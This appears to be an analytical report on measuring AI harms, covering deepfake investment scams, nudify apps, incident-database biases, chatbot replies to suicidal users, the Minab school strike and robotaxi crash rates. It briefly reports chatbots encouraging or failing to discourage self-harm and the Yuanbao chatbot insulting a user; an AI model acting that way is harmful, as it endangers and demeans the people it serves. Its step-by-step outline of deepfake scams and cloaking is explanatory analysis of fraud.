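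Automated publishing also saves money in local news. NewsBreak, a popular American news app, used AI to help write articles about places where it had no reporters. Around Christmas 2023, it published a story about a shooting in Bridgeton, New Jersey, that had not happened, according to a 2024 Reuters investigation. Reuters also found that a Colorado food bank had to turn people away because the app had given the wrong times for its food distribution. As with false statements from chatbots, this kind of harm can happen without anyone intending it. A small town may have no other news outlet to contradict a false story, and an article that few people read earns too little to pay for an editor.

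The ease of creating fake accounts matters as much as the ease of generating text. Before Bulgaria's election in 2026, a network of allegedly fake Facebook profiles reportedly amplified posts by the party There Is Such a People, using profile pictures that appeared to be AI-generated. A web search can expose a fake profile that uses a stolen photograph, but a generated face has no original to find. Atherton points out that the harm in such a case comes from amplification rather than from a single viral fake, so the profiles can cause harm without posting anything false.

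Ranking can extend the reach of such a network. Li and Gao describe past engagement with a post as one input to X's prediction model. If another platform's model works similarly, an operator who paid for a few hundred likes from fake accounts could raise the model's estimate of how real users will react, and the feed would then show the post to more of them.

Publishing a lot doesn't necessarily persuade people, though. Platforms remove fake accounts, spam often goes unread, and there is no good evidence that the Bulgarian network changed anyone's vote. AkiraBot wasted many website owners' time, but its effect on each was small.

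### The deepfake scam, step by step

Scams and impersonation were the largest group in Atherton's two sets of new records. A typical investment scam has four steps:

1. The scammer copies the face or voice of someone the victim trusts. Politicians, doctors and television presenters are easy targets because there are hours of recordings of them online.
2. The scammer buys adverts on a social media platform. The advert system then looks for users who are likely to click.
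3. The advert leads to a fake website. In a case from June 2026, adverts on Reddit reportedly combined deepfake news segments with copies of real media sites to promote fake AI investment platforms.
4. The victim makes a payment, often a small one at first. The site may show invented profits to encourage larger payments, and bank transfers and cryptocurrency are hard to recover.

Scammers can also hide their fake sites with cloaking software, which shows a harmless page to a platform's reviewers and the scam page to potential victims. One network of AI-themed investment scams reportedly used such software across 15,500 web domains.

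Individual victims can lose large sums. A self-employed father in Somerset, England, reportedly lost £140,000 after seeing a deepfake of the consumer adviser Martin Lewis on Facebook. A senior in Ontario lost nearly $1 million in a cryptocurrency scam that used a fake video of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. Scammers who clone a voice don't need an advert or a website. A man in Washington state reportedly lost $13,000 to a caller who used what seemed to be an AI copy of his daughter's voice.

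Official totals are much larger, but they cover more than deepfakes. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, including about $6.6 billion from investment fraud. It groups losses by type of fraud rather than by the tools used, so the totals don't show how much of the loss involved deepfakes. Victims often can't tell whether a voice or video was synthetic, and many never report the crime.

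It's also uncertain how much of this money scammers would have taken without AI. Lewis sued Facebook in 2018 over fake adverts that used his name and ordinary photographs of him, so this type of scam is older than convincing deepfakes. A deepfake video of Lewis is probably more persuasive than a photograph, but measuring the difference would require data on how many people paid after seeing each kind of advert. Only the scammers and perhaps the platforms have that data.

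### Harm that doesn't depend on belief

A sexual deepfake can do most of its damage even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake, unlike a scam video, which fails if the victim realises this. The person in the picture has lost control over an intimate image of themselves, and classmates or colleagues may still share it, joke about it or use it to threaten them.

A "nudify" app needs only an ordinary photograph of a clothed person to generate a nude image of them. The recent cases Atherton lists include students in Tasmania who reportedly made pornographic images of female classmates, and a former New Orleans teacher who allegedly made fake nudes from girls' social media photos. Someone also used apparently AI-generated nude images to extort a man in Wichita, Kansas. Such blackmail works because the victim fears that the images will circulate, and proving afterwards that they were fake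 wouldn't undo the humiliation.

Labels and corrections, two common remedies for deepfakes, therefore do little for people shown in fake nudes. A "made with AI" label may stop a false political video from misleading voters, but it doesn't make a fake nude acceptable. Removing the images quickly and stopping the apps that make them help more. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Prosecutors have used the act against men in New Jersey and Texas who allegedly published deepfake pornography.

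### When several systems produce one harm

Many of these harms involve more than one AI system. Suppose a scammer uses a video generator to fake a clip of a famous doctor recommending a bogus medicine, and a chatbot to write the website that sells it. The scammer then pays a platform to advertise the video. The platform's advert system shows it to 50,000 people who have clicked on health adverts, and 200 of them buy the medicine.

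Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to internal Meta documents, users who clicked on scam adverts were likely to see more of them, because the company's system matches adverts to people's interests. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view of its work against fraud.

A researcher who assigns one system to each incident will probably put this scam under deepfakes, because the fake doctor makes it newsworthy. A hundred such scams would then add 100 to the deepfake total and nothing to the totals for chatbots and recommendation systems. If the researcher instead counts every system involved, each of the three totals rises by 100, and their shares of these scams add up to 300%.

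Neither method measures how much each system contributed. The scammer could have used a photograph instead of a generated video and would perhaps have had fewer buyers, but the video might have reached almost nobody without the advert system. The count could therefore leave out the system that most affected the number of victims.

The AI Incident Database's platform tags don't solve this problem, because a platform gets the same tag whether its software sought out likely victims or merely hosted a video that someone had linked to. All the systems in this example are software-only, so the choice between them wouldn't affect Paligo's 49%, but it could easily change the ranking of chatbots, recommendation systems and deepfakes.

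## Does a larger share of incidents mean a larger share of harm?

A technology's share of incident records is a poor guide to its share of harm. The number of records depends on how often a system hurts people, but also on how much people use it and how readily the press reports its failures. Counting incidents also gives a chatbot's rude reply the same weight as an attack that killed 150 people. A few conclusions still hold, mainly those about whether a kind of harm happens at all and those based on very large differences.

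### What a count of records combines

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a raw incident count mixes three things: how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and how likely the harm is to be noticed and reported. The team includes McGregor, so this criticism comes partly from inside the AIID. The argument amounts to a formula:

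recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × chance of being recorded

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as conversations held or miles driven. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Suppose that in one year people hold 100 million conversations with a popular chatbot, while local authorities run 1 million benefit claims through a little-known screening program:

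| | Chatbot | Screening program |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 100,000,000 conversations | 1,000,000 claims |
| Harm rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmful events | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of being recorded | 20% | 5% |
| Records | 20 | 5 |

Although the chatbot is 100 times safer per use, the two systems cause the same number of harmful events. The chatbot still has 80% of the records because reporters are more likely to hear about its mistakes. A researcher needs to know the chance that a harmful event is recorded to estimate the number of events from the records, and also needs the exposure to calculate the harm rate, but Paligo had neither.

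The same three factors can explain why yearly counts have grown. Booth reports that incidents in the AIID rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Exposure certainly grew, as ChatGPT went from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. Atherton attributes part of the rise in recorded incidents to closer media scrutiny. If exposure doubled while records rose by half, and reporting habits stayed the same, the harm rate would have fallen by a quarter.

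Falling counts are just as hard to interpret. Booth found that reports of discrimination by AI decreased in 2025. Systems may have become fairer, or journalists may have covered chatbots and deepfakes instead.

### A method borrowed from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have a similar problem, since they rarely know how many people a pathogen has reached and many cases go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues adapt their methods to AI. An analyst first writes a question with four parts, which the researchers call SORT. In their main case study, on chatbots and self-harm, the parts are:

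- **Subject:** conversations between people in the US and conversational AI systems.
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- **Risk event:** the system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year, with 2024 compared to 2025.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answer. For example, a question about teenagers who died would match far fewer events than this one, which includes every inadequate reply.

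The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for both periods, using the highest of four tiers that the evidence allows. The first tier is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes. The second combines partial sources, with incident databases supplying a minimum for the harm. The third is a plausible range from experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate, which is the fourth tier. The researchers treat a missing estimate as a finding, because it shows that nobody can currently measure that harm.

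Comparing the two periods then puts the question in one of four categories:

| Exposure | Harm rate | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Escalating |
| Rising | Falling | Mitigating |
| Falling | Rising | Concentrating |
| Falling | Falling | Receding |

"Mitigating" doesn't mean that total harm is falling. If exposure triples and the harm rate halves, total harm still rises by half.

The estimates are rough, so the researchers also calculate how confident they can be in the category. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means a 95% chance that the true number is between half and double the estimate. A program then draws many random values within those limits and calculates how often each category results. The flatter a trend is, or the less clear its direction, the more weight the program gives to "unclassifiable."

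### Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for matching records. They found two for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three described safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies, and three were broader accounts of a problem.

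The model also estimated how many instances each record stood for. The number of records rose sixfold, from two for 2024 to 12 for 2025, while the estimated number of instances rose at least 5,000-fold, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase in instances came from two of the broad accounts. One was about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about chatbot characters apparently designed to promote harms including suicide. Neither the increase in records nor the increase in estimated instances is much evidence of the real trend.

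The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Once the researchers removed general articles and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

No public source gives the number of relevant conversations, so the researchers estimated it from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so that is over a million people a week (Dataconomy, 2025). OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figure considerably.

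The calculation then had three steps:

1. From ChatGPT's user totals, its share of web traffic to AI services and the share of its users in the US, the researchers estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They applied the 0.15% to each month's users and added up the months.
3. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the replies fell short: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

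| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with an inadequate reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The analysis classified the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. With an uncertainty factor of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the program assigned weights of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". This estimate suggests that chatbots were becoming safer per conversation while total harm grew, although someone who saw only the incident records would have concluded that they were becoming much more dangerous.

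The figure of 4 million is probably much too high, because OpenAI's test conversations were deliberately difficult, and the company states that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. If the figures for both years were equally exaggerated, though, the trend would be the same. Most of these replies wouldn't have led to an injury.

The size of the improvement is a more serious problem for the classification. A fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but clinicians who compared replies for OpenAI found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the October 2025 model than from the earlier GPT-4o. I roughly calculate from the same user numbers that this smaller improvement would put the 2025 harm rate at 70% to 80% of the 2024 rate, instead of a little over half. "Unclassifiable" would then become the most likely result under the researchers' formula. I therefore consider the fall in the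 harm rate likely but not established.

The estimate also assumes that the 0.15% figure applied to every chatbot throughout both years, so the threefold growth in exposure comes entirely from growth in users. Companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and tend to validate what users tell them, could have a different trend.

Yearly totals can also hide a rise and fall within the year. On the same assumptions, inadequate replies would have peaked at roughly 600,000 a month in July 2025, then fallen to about 130,000 by December, close to the January 2024 level. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect such a change when it happens within one period.

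OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but doesn't update the 0.15% figure. Exposure has probably kept growing, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it. In October, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

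### Four records that each count as one

The formula counts every record as one event, but many records cover more than one. In another of their case studies, Mengesha and colleagues found six records of wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches in 2022 and six in 2024. The 2022 records covered six arrests, while the 2024 records covered between 15 and 71. For deepfake investment scams in 2025, 21 records covered between 23 and 970,166 victims.

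Records also differ in how badly they affect each person. These four have equal weight in a count:

| Record | What reportedly happened | Scale | News reports and other sources attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1382 | A chatbot insulted a user who wanted help with code | One user | 1 |
| 1585 | Discord's moderation system banned people over harmless images | More than 8,000 accounts | 2 |
| 1824 | A romance-scam ring used voice-changing software | More than 20,000 victims | 4 |
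| 1492 | A US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran | At least 150 deaths | 2 |

Only the first is likely to have been among Paligo's 1,406, since the others have much higher incident numbers. The number of reports attached to an incident doesn't measure its severity either. The school strike has two reports, while Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016, has 28.

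In Incident 1382 in the AI Incident Database, Yuanbao, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Tencent, reportedly called a user's request "stupid" and told the user to "get lost". Tencent apologised. Being insulted by software is unpleasant, but it is probably among the mildest harms that would qualify as an incident.

The Discord bans affected thousands of people. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026), the system flagged images such as spreadsheets and chessboards, and a bug then turned temporary upload limits into account bans. Discord later restored the accounts. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, so the bug affected about one user in 25,000.

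Victims of the romance scam lost an average of roughly $1,400 each, based on the totals in the AI Incident Database's *Voice cloning impersonation scammers*. AI was only one of the ring's tools. Focus Taiwan's *57 indicted over NT$900 million voice-cloning romance scam* (2026) describes staff who posed as women in online chats, and real women who met the victims and collected gifts. Voice-cloning software let other members imitate those women on the phone. The ring could presumably have cheated many of the same men without it.

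### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, US forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in southern Iran. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* reports that at least 150 civilians were killed, many of them children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts the number at over 170.

The US military used AI in the wider campaign. Klare reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data and supports decisions, to identify priority targets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. It is much less clear that AI caused this strike.

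The evidence so far suggests that old information was the main problem. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a report that a preliminary military investigation found the US responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data. An American official also said that an intelligence error about the location was probably the cause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school had once been part of a naval base, but a wall had separated the two since 2015. The Decoder reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, using a tool that was not linked to the official target database.

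Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that AI might even have prevented the attack, because an internet search could have revealed the school. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI targeting systems amplify existing failures by changing how people make military and legal judgements. For example, officers who have to approve hundreds of targets a day have less time to check each one.

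The AIID's test is whether an incident would have happened in much the same way without AI. The public evidence doesn't settle that for the strike, and the Pentagon had made no official statement by mid-July. The MIT labels on the record, which a language model assigned, nevertheless give AI as the main cause.

The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for the strike, dated five days apart and both with AI-written summaries. *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) attributes the attack partly to Maven's recommendations, while *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) attributes it to a system that was "reportedly Claude". According to Mengesha and colleagues, the monitor groups related articles only within a rolling four-day window, which probably explains the duplicate.

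Counting deaths instead of records would not solve the problem, because a ranking of AI systems by deaths could depend on whether the researcher includes this one strike. It probably caused more deaths than are alleged in all the current lawsuits against OpenAI.

### Scoring severity

The MIT AI Incident Tracker tries to separate serious incidents from trivial ones by rating them on 13 types of harm. The Minab strike, for instance, might rate as catastrophic for physical harm and negligible for financial loss. Ten of the types come from CSET's work. MIT added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which broadly means damage to people's ability to tell what is true.

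In the MIT AI Incident Tracker, "negligible" harm of a given type includes no reported harm of that type, and one incident can count under several types. Readers can filter the yearly numbers to see the worst cases separately, which allows a fairer comparison than a plain count.

To turn thirteen ratings per incident into a single ranking of technologies, however, someone has to decide how many minor harms equal one severe harm. Suppose one technology has 100 incidents at the second level and another has five at the fourth. If each incident scores points equal to its level, the first technology leads by 200 points to 20. If a first-level incident instead scores one point and each level is worth ten times the one below, the second technology leads by 5,000 to 1,000. The tracker's data can't show which weights are right, because choosing them is a judgement about values.

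The ratings also depend on what reporters wrote. If an article leaves out a severe injury, the language model's rating can't reflect it, and the model may score an allegation as though it were a fact.

### What the news misses

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harmful event must pass through to enter an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. That record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. The chances of passing each stage multiply. An event with a 50% chance at each stage has a 1.6% chance of entering the database, while an event with a 90% chance at each stage has a 53% chance, which makes it 34 times as likely to be counted.

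Sudden, dramatic events are the most likely to be recorded as incidents. The researchers cite an American chatbot whose shocking reply spreads on social media and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. They also imagine a case that would go unrecorded, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

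Harm that builds up slowly is hard to report even when journalists are interested. Simon Mylius, one of the researchers behind the MIT tracker, told Booth that privacy problems, the erosion of rights and misinformation are less obvious in any single incident but add up to significant harm.

The AIID can easily miss a harm reported only in a local language, partly because of how it finds reports. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors said they submit articles they happen to come across, although some use keyword alerts, language models and translation software to find more.

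The search through Kosovo's press shows how much one editor can change this. The records Atherton added include a fake video of the parliament's speaker from August 2025, so some events had been missing for most of a year. At Kosovo's rate of fifteen records for about 1.6 million people, Germany would have nearly 800, equal to more than 40% of the whole database. The comparison is unfair because political fakes cluster around Kosovo's elections, but it gives some idea of how many incidents a similar search elsewhere might find.

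### What survives these biases

Atherton told Booth that news is still one of the best public sources on AI harm, even though journalists cover only some incidents and only some of those reach the database. That seems right, because news covers many kinds of harm, often explains in detail how each one happened, and is the only public source for many of them. Mengesha and colleagues criticise raw counts but still use the AIID to set minimums and work out which questions to ask.

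News reports are good evidence that a type of harm exists. One well-documented case of a chatbot misleading a customer proves that it can happen, even if the database is unrepresentative. Counting the records after removing duplicates, safety tests and unsupported allegations can also give a minimum number of events.

A very large difference in recorded incidents can also reflect a real difference despite reporting bias, especially if the bias probably makes the difference look smaller. Paligo found software-only systems in 3.2 times as many records as vehicles and mobile robots. Vehicles and robots could have caused more incidents only if their incidents were less than a third as likely to be recorded as software incidents. Among serious events, vehicle incidents are probably more likely to be recorded, since a bad crash leaves a wreck, witnesses and a police report, while an unfair score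 or a harmful reply may leave no trace outside one person's account. Software probably causes more incidents than vehicles and robots, but not necessarily more deaths or more harm overall.

Small differences in incident counts are unreliable. Chatbots and scams differ by one record in Atherton's two sets of new records, and an afternoon spent searching another country's newspapers could erase that difference.

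A trend in the records is convincing only if someone has checked that reporting stayed much the same. Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing two periods is more reliable than estimating a total, because a stable bias cancels out. If the database captures one event in 100 every year, then when records double, events have doubled too. But the Kosovo search changed what the database captured within a single quarter, and press interest in chatbots has also changed quickly.

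Incident records alone can't show which technology is more dangerous to use, because that also depends on how much each one is used. For most AI systems, companies don't publish enough to estimate this. Self-driving cars are the main exception, since the industry publishes estimates of the miles its cars drive and US rules require companies to report certain crashes.

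## Are robots and autonomous vehicles safer, or only less common?

Waymo's robotaxis, the driverless cars with the best public data, are both safer than human drivers and rare. Waymo reports that they have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the streets where they operate. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, a distance that all US drivers together cover in about 45 minutes. Rarity is therefore probably one reason vehicles and mobile robots make up only 15.1% of Paligo's records. It is much harder to separate safety from rarity for driver-assistance systems, other robotaxis and robots.

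### What companies must report after a crash

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving two kinds of automation. An automated driving system does all the driving under set conditions, such as on particular streets. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

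| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage | Report the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

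According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the order names 106 companies, and the regulator expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,700 involving driver assistance. The first figure includes crashes of test cars with a safety driver on board as well as driverless cars.

Companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drive. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects, not to compare technologies. The agency can still ask for mileage during an investigation. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to argue for including mileage. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, objects that the latest version of the order no longer requires some reports that companies used to file and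 does little about companies that underreport.

### From crashes to a crash rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, usually in millions. Waymo's figures up to June 2026 imply about 182 crashes in which someone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault:

1. 182 crashes ÷ 271.3 million miles = 0.67 crashes per million miles.
2. The company's estimate for human drivers on similar streets is 3.77 per million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, that would be about 1,023 crashes.
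3. The difference is 841 crashes, or 82%.

Luck affects any count of rare events, so if the fleet drove the same distance again, it might have 160 crashes or 205. Allowing for this, the 95% range for the reduction is 79% to 85%, assuming the estimate for human drivers is exactly right.

Without the mileage, the number of crashes can give the wrong impression. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its rate per mile fell, as Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported. Nationally, Mengesha and colleagues found 537 NHTSA records of automated driving systems in crashes with injury or damage in 2024, and 1,021 in 2025. Waymo accounts for about two thirds of NHTSA's reports, and its driverless cars covered roughly 120 million miles in 2025, more than double their total for the previous four years. (NHTSA also stopped requiring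 reports of some minor crashes in June 2025, so the two years aren't strictly comparable.)

It is also easy to compare robotaxis with the wrong human crash rate. In 2022, the US had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are, relative to human drivers.

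News-based records are a poor substitute for crash reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided the AI Incident Database's autonomous-vehicle incidents by the autonomous miles driven in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles, close to the human crash rate. But the incidents include near misses and come from many places, not only California. The study warns against reading much into the similarity.

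### Waymo compared with human drivers

The main independent study is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. IIHS researchers read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024, then removed duplicates and events that weren't crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to the police, and compared that group with police records of human crashes.

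This step matters because companies report much smaller bumps than people do. Until the 2025 change, a robotaxi scraping its underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers leave around half of their crashes unreported, including a third of those that cause injuries.

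| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes counted | Those a person would report to police | Those that injured anyone |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 1.28 | 0.67 |
| Human rate per million miles | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Difference overall | 68% lower | 82% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
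| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

The IIHS rates are based on 64 Waymo crashes and 900,509 human ones, according to Collision Repair Mag. With so few Waymo crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The Austin result is very weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the study's average rate, human drivers would have two or three crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result by around 40 percentage points. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin.

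San Francisco is more puzzling because it is Waymo's worst large city in one comparison and its best in the other. The benchmark probably explains part of this. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and its injury rate for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The two studies also cover different years and different kinds of crash. Both find an improvement, but anyone quoting a single percentage for the city should say which benchmark it uses.

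The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's figures show 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected at the human rate (15 instead of 404), and 93% fewer involving pedestrians (7 instead of 93). Rear-end injury crashes are down only 48% (88 instead of 169), and they make up about half of the remaining injury crashes.

Most robotaxi collisions happen when another driver runs into the robotaxi. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort crash reports from every US operator of automated driving systems. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times it was hit from behind. Among human drivers, the two are equally common. Abrupt braking by driverless cars could cause some of these collisions, and the ratio would then make their driving look safer than it is. Jang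 looked for signs of this and found none, although the test was indirect.

### How well the comparison holds up

Waymo's employees did much of the research behind its figures, and the company chose its own benchmark. But the crash counts come from mandatory reports, and anyone can download the list of crashes and repeat the calculation. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers, the most recent covering 56.7 million miles. IIHS independently found a large reduction, though it relied on the mileage Waymo chose to publish.

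Waymo increases the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which makes its own reduction larger. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deploys, and its rate for those is also 82% lower than the human rate.

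The average human driver is a fairly easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Insurance claims provide a partial answer. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody knows exactly how many miles such people drive.

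Critics also point out that Waymo picks its roads. Quartz (2026) notes that its cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. None of its main cities gets much snow. During the IIHS study, the cars also stayed off freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Both comparisons also leave out human crashes on freeways, so they are fair for city streets but don't show how the cars would do elsewhere. Waymo has since begun driving on freeways, and *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, calculates human crash rates for them. Waymo's public comparison still uses surface streets only.

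About half of driverless crashes happen with nobody in the robotaxi, so there are fewer people to hurt. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. When the robotaxi had people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes.

The safety comparison also depends on how many miles Waymo drives without passengers. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If half of all 271.3 million miles were empty, Waymo would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger. That is still 64% below the human rate, but the advantage is smaller than in the headline figure.

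There is much less evidence about deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have at most one death over that distance about 14% of the time. To be 95% confident of beating a human rate of 1.25, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death, or about 380 million with one. City streets may also have a different death rate from the country as a whole.

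Waymo's published comparison groups crashes that caused deaths with those that caused serious injuries, so it doesn't measure deaths separately. It implies three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. That difference is too large to plausibly be chance, and it is a good reason to expect fewer deaths as well.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

Tesla's driver assistance needs separate treatment because a person is supposed to supervise it. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), Tesla reports about 1.5 million miles per minor collision on non-highway roads with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), compared with about 0.23 million for a broader benchmark. That is about 0.7 minor collisions per million miles, compared with 4.3.

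Unlike Waymo's result, this one measures the driver and the software together. If the system steers towards a cyclist and the driver grabs the wheel in time, the collision count doesn't include the software's error. Drivers may also switch the system off when conditions are difficult. The benchmark is average driving rather than similar people driving similar cars. A better test would compare the same owners on the same roads with the system on and off, and would also count how often they had to intervene.

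NHTSA's reports can't settle the question. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, so a manufacturer may never learn of a crash or know whether the system was on. A company whose cars automatically send back detailed data will report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. In a fatal Tesla crash into a Texas home, listed by Atherton, it was the driver who reportedly said that driver assistance was engaged.

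Tesla also runs robotaxis, but IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so it couldn't calculate a rate for any other company. An AI-written entry in the OECD's monitor describes a Tesla robotaxi hitting a dog in Austin and an NHTSA investigation into how the company's cameras perform in poor visibility. The entry is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show how often such collisions happen.

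IIHS counted 10 Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police, compared with 89 for Waymo and 50 for Cruise. These counts include supervised driving. Without mileage figures, Zoox's low count could mean that its vehicles drove safely or that its fleet was small. In two later incidents, a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposite lane and stopped near oncoming traffic, and another hit an open car door in San Francisco, allegedly injuring someone.

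The US order doesn't cover crashes in China. The AI Incident Database has a few Chinese cases, including one in which Zhuzhou suspended Hellobike's robotaxi service after a vehicle struck two pedestrians in December 2025. Judging whether Chinese robotaxis are safer than local drivers would require Chinese mileage and crash rates rather than American benchmarks.

### Harm without a crash

A crash rate can miss serious failures. In March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact, so if the robotaxi touched nothing, the delay wouldn't count as one. The miles it drove that day would still count, making the crash rate look very slightly better.

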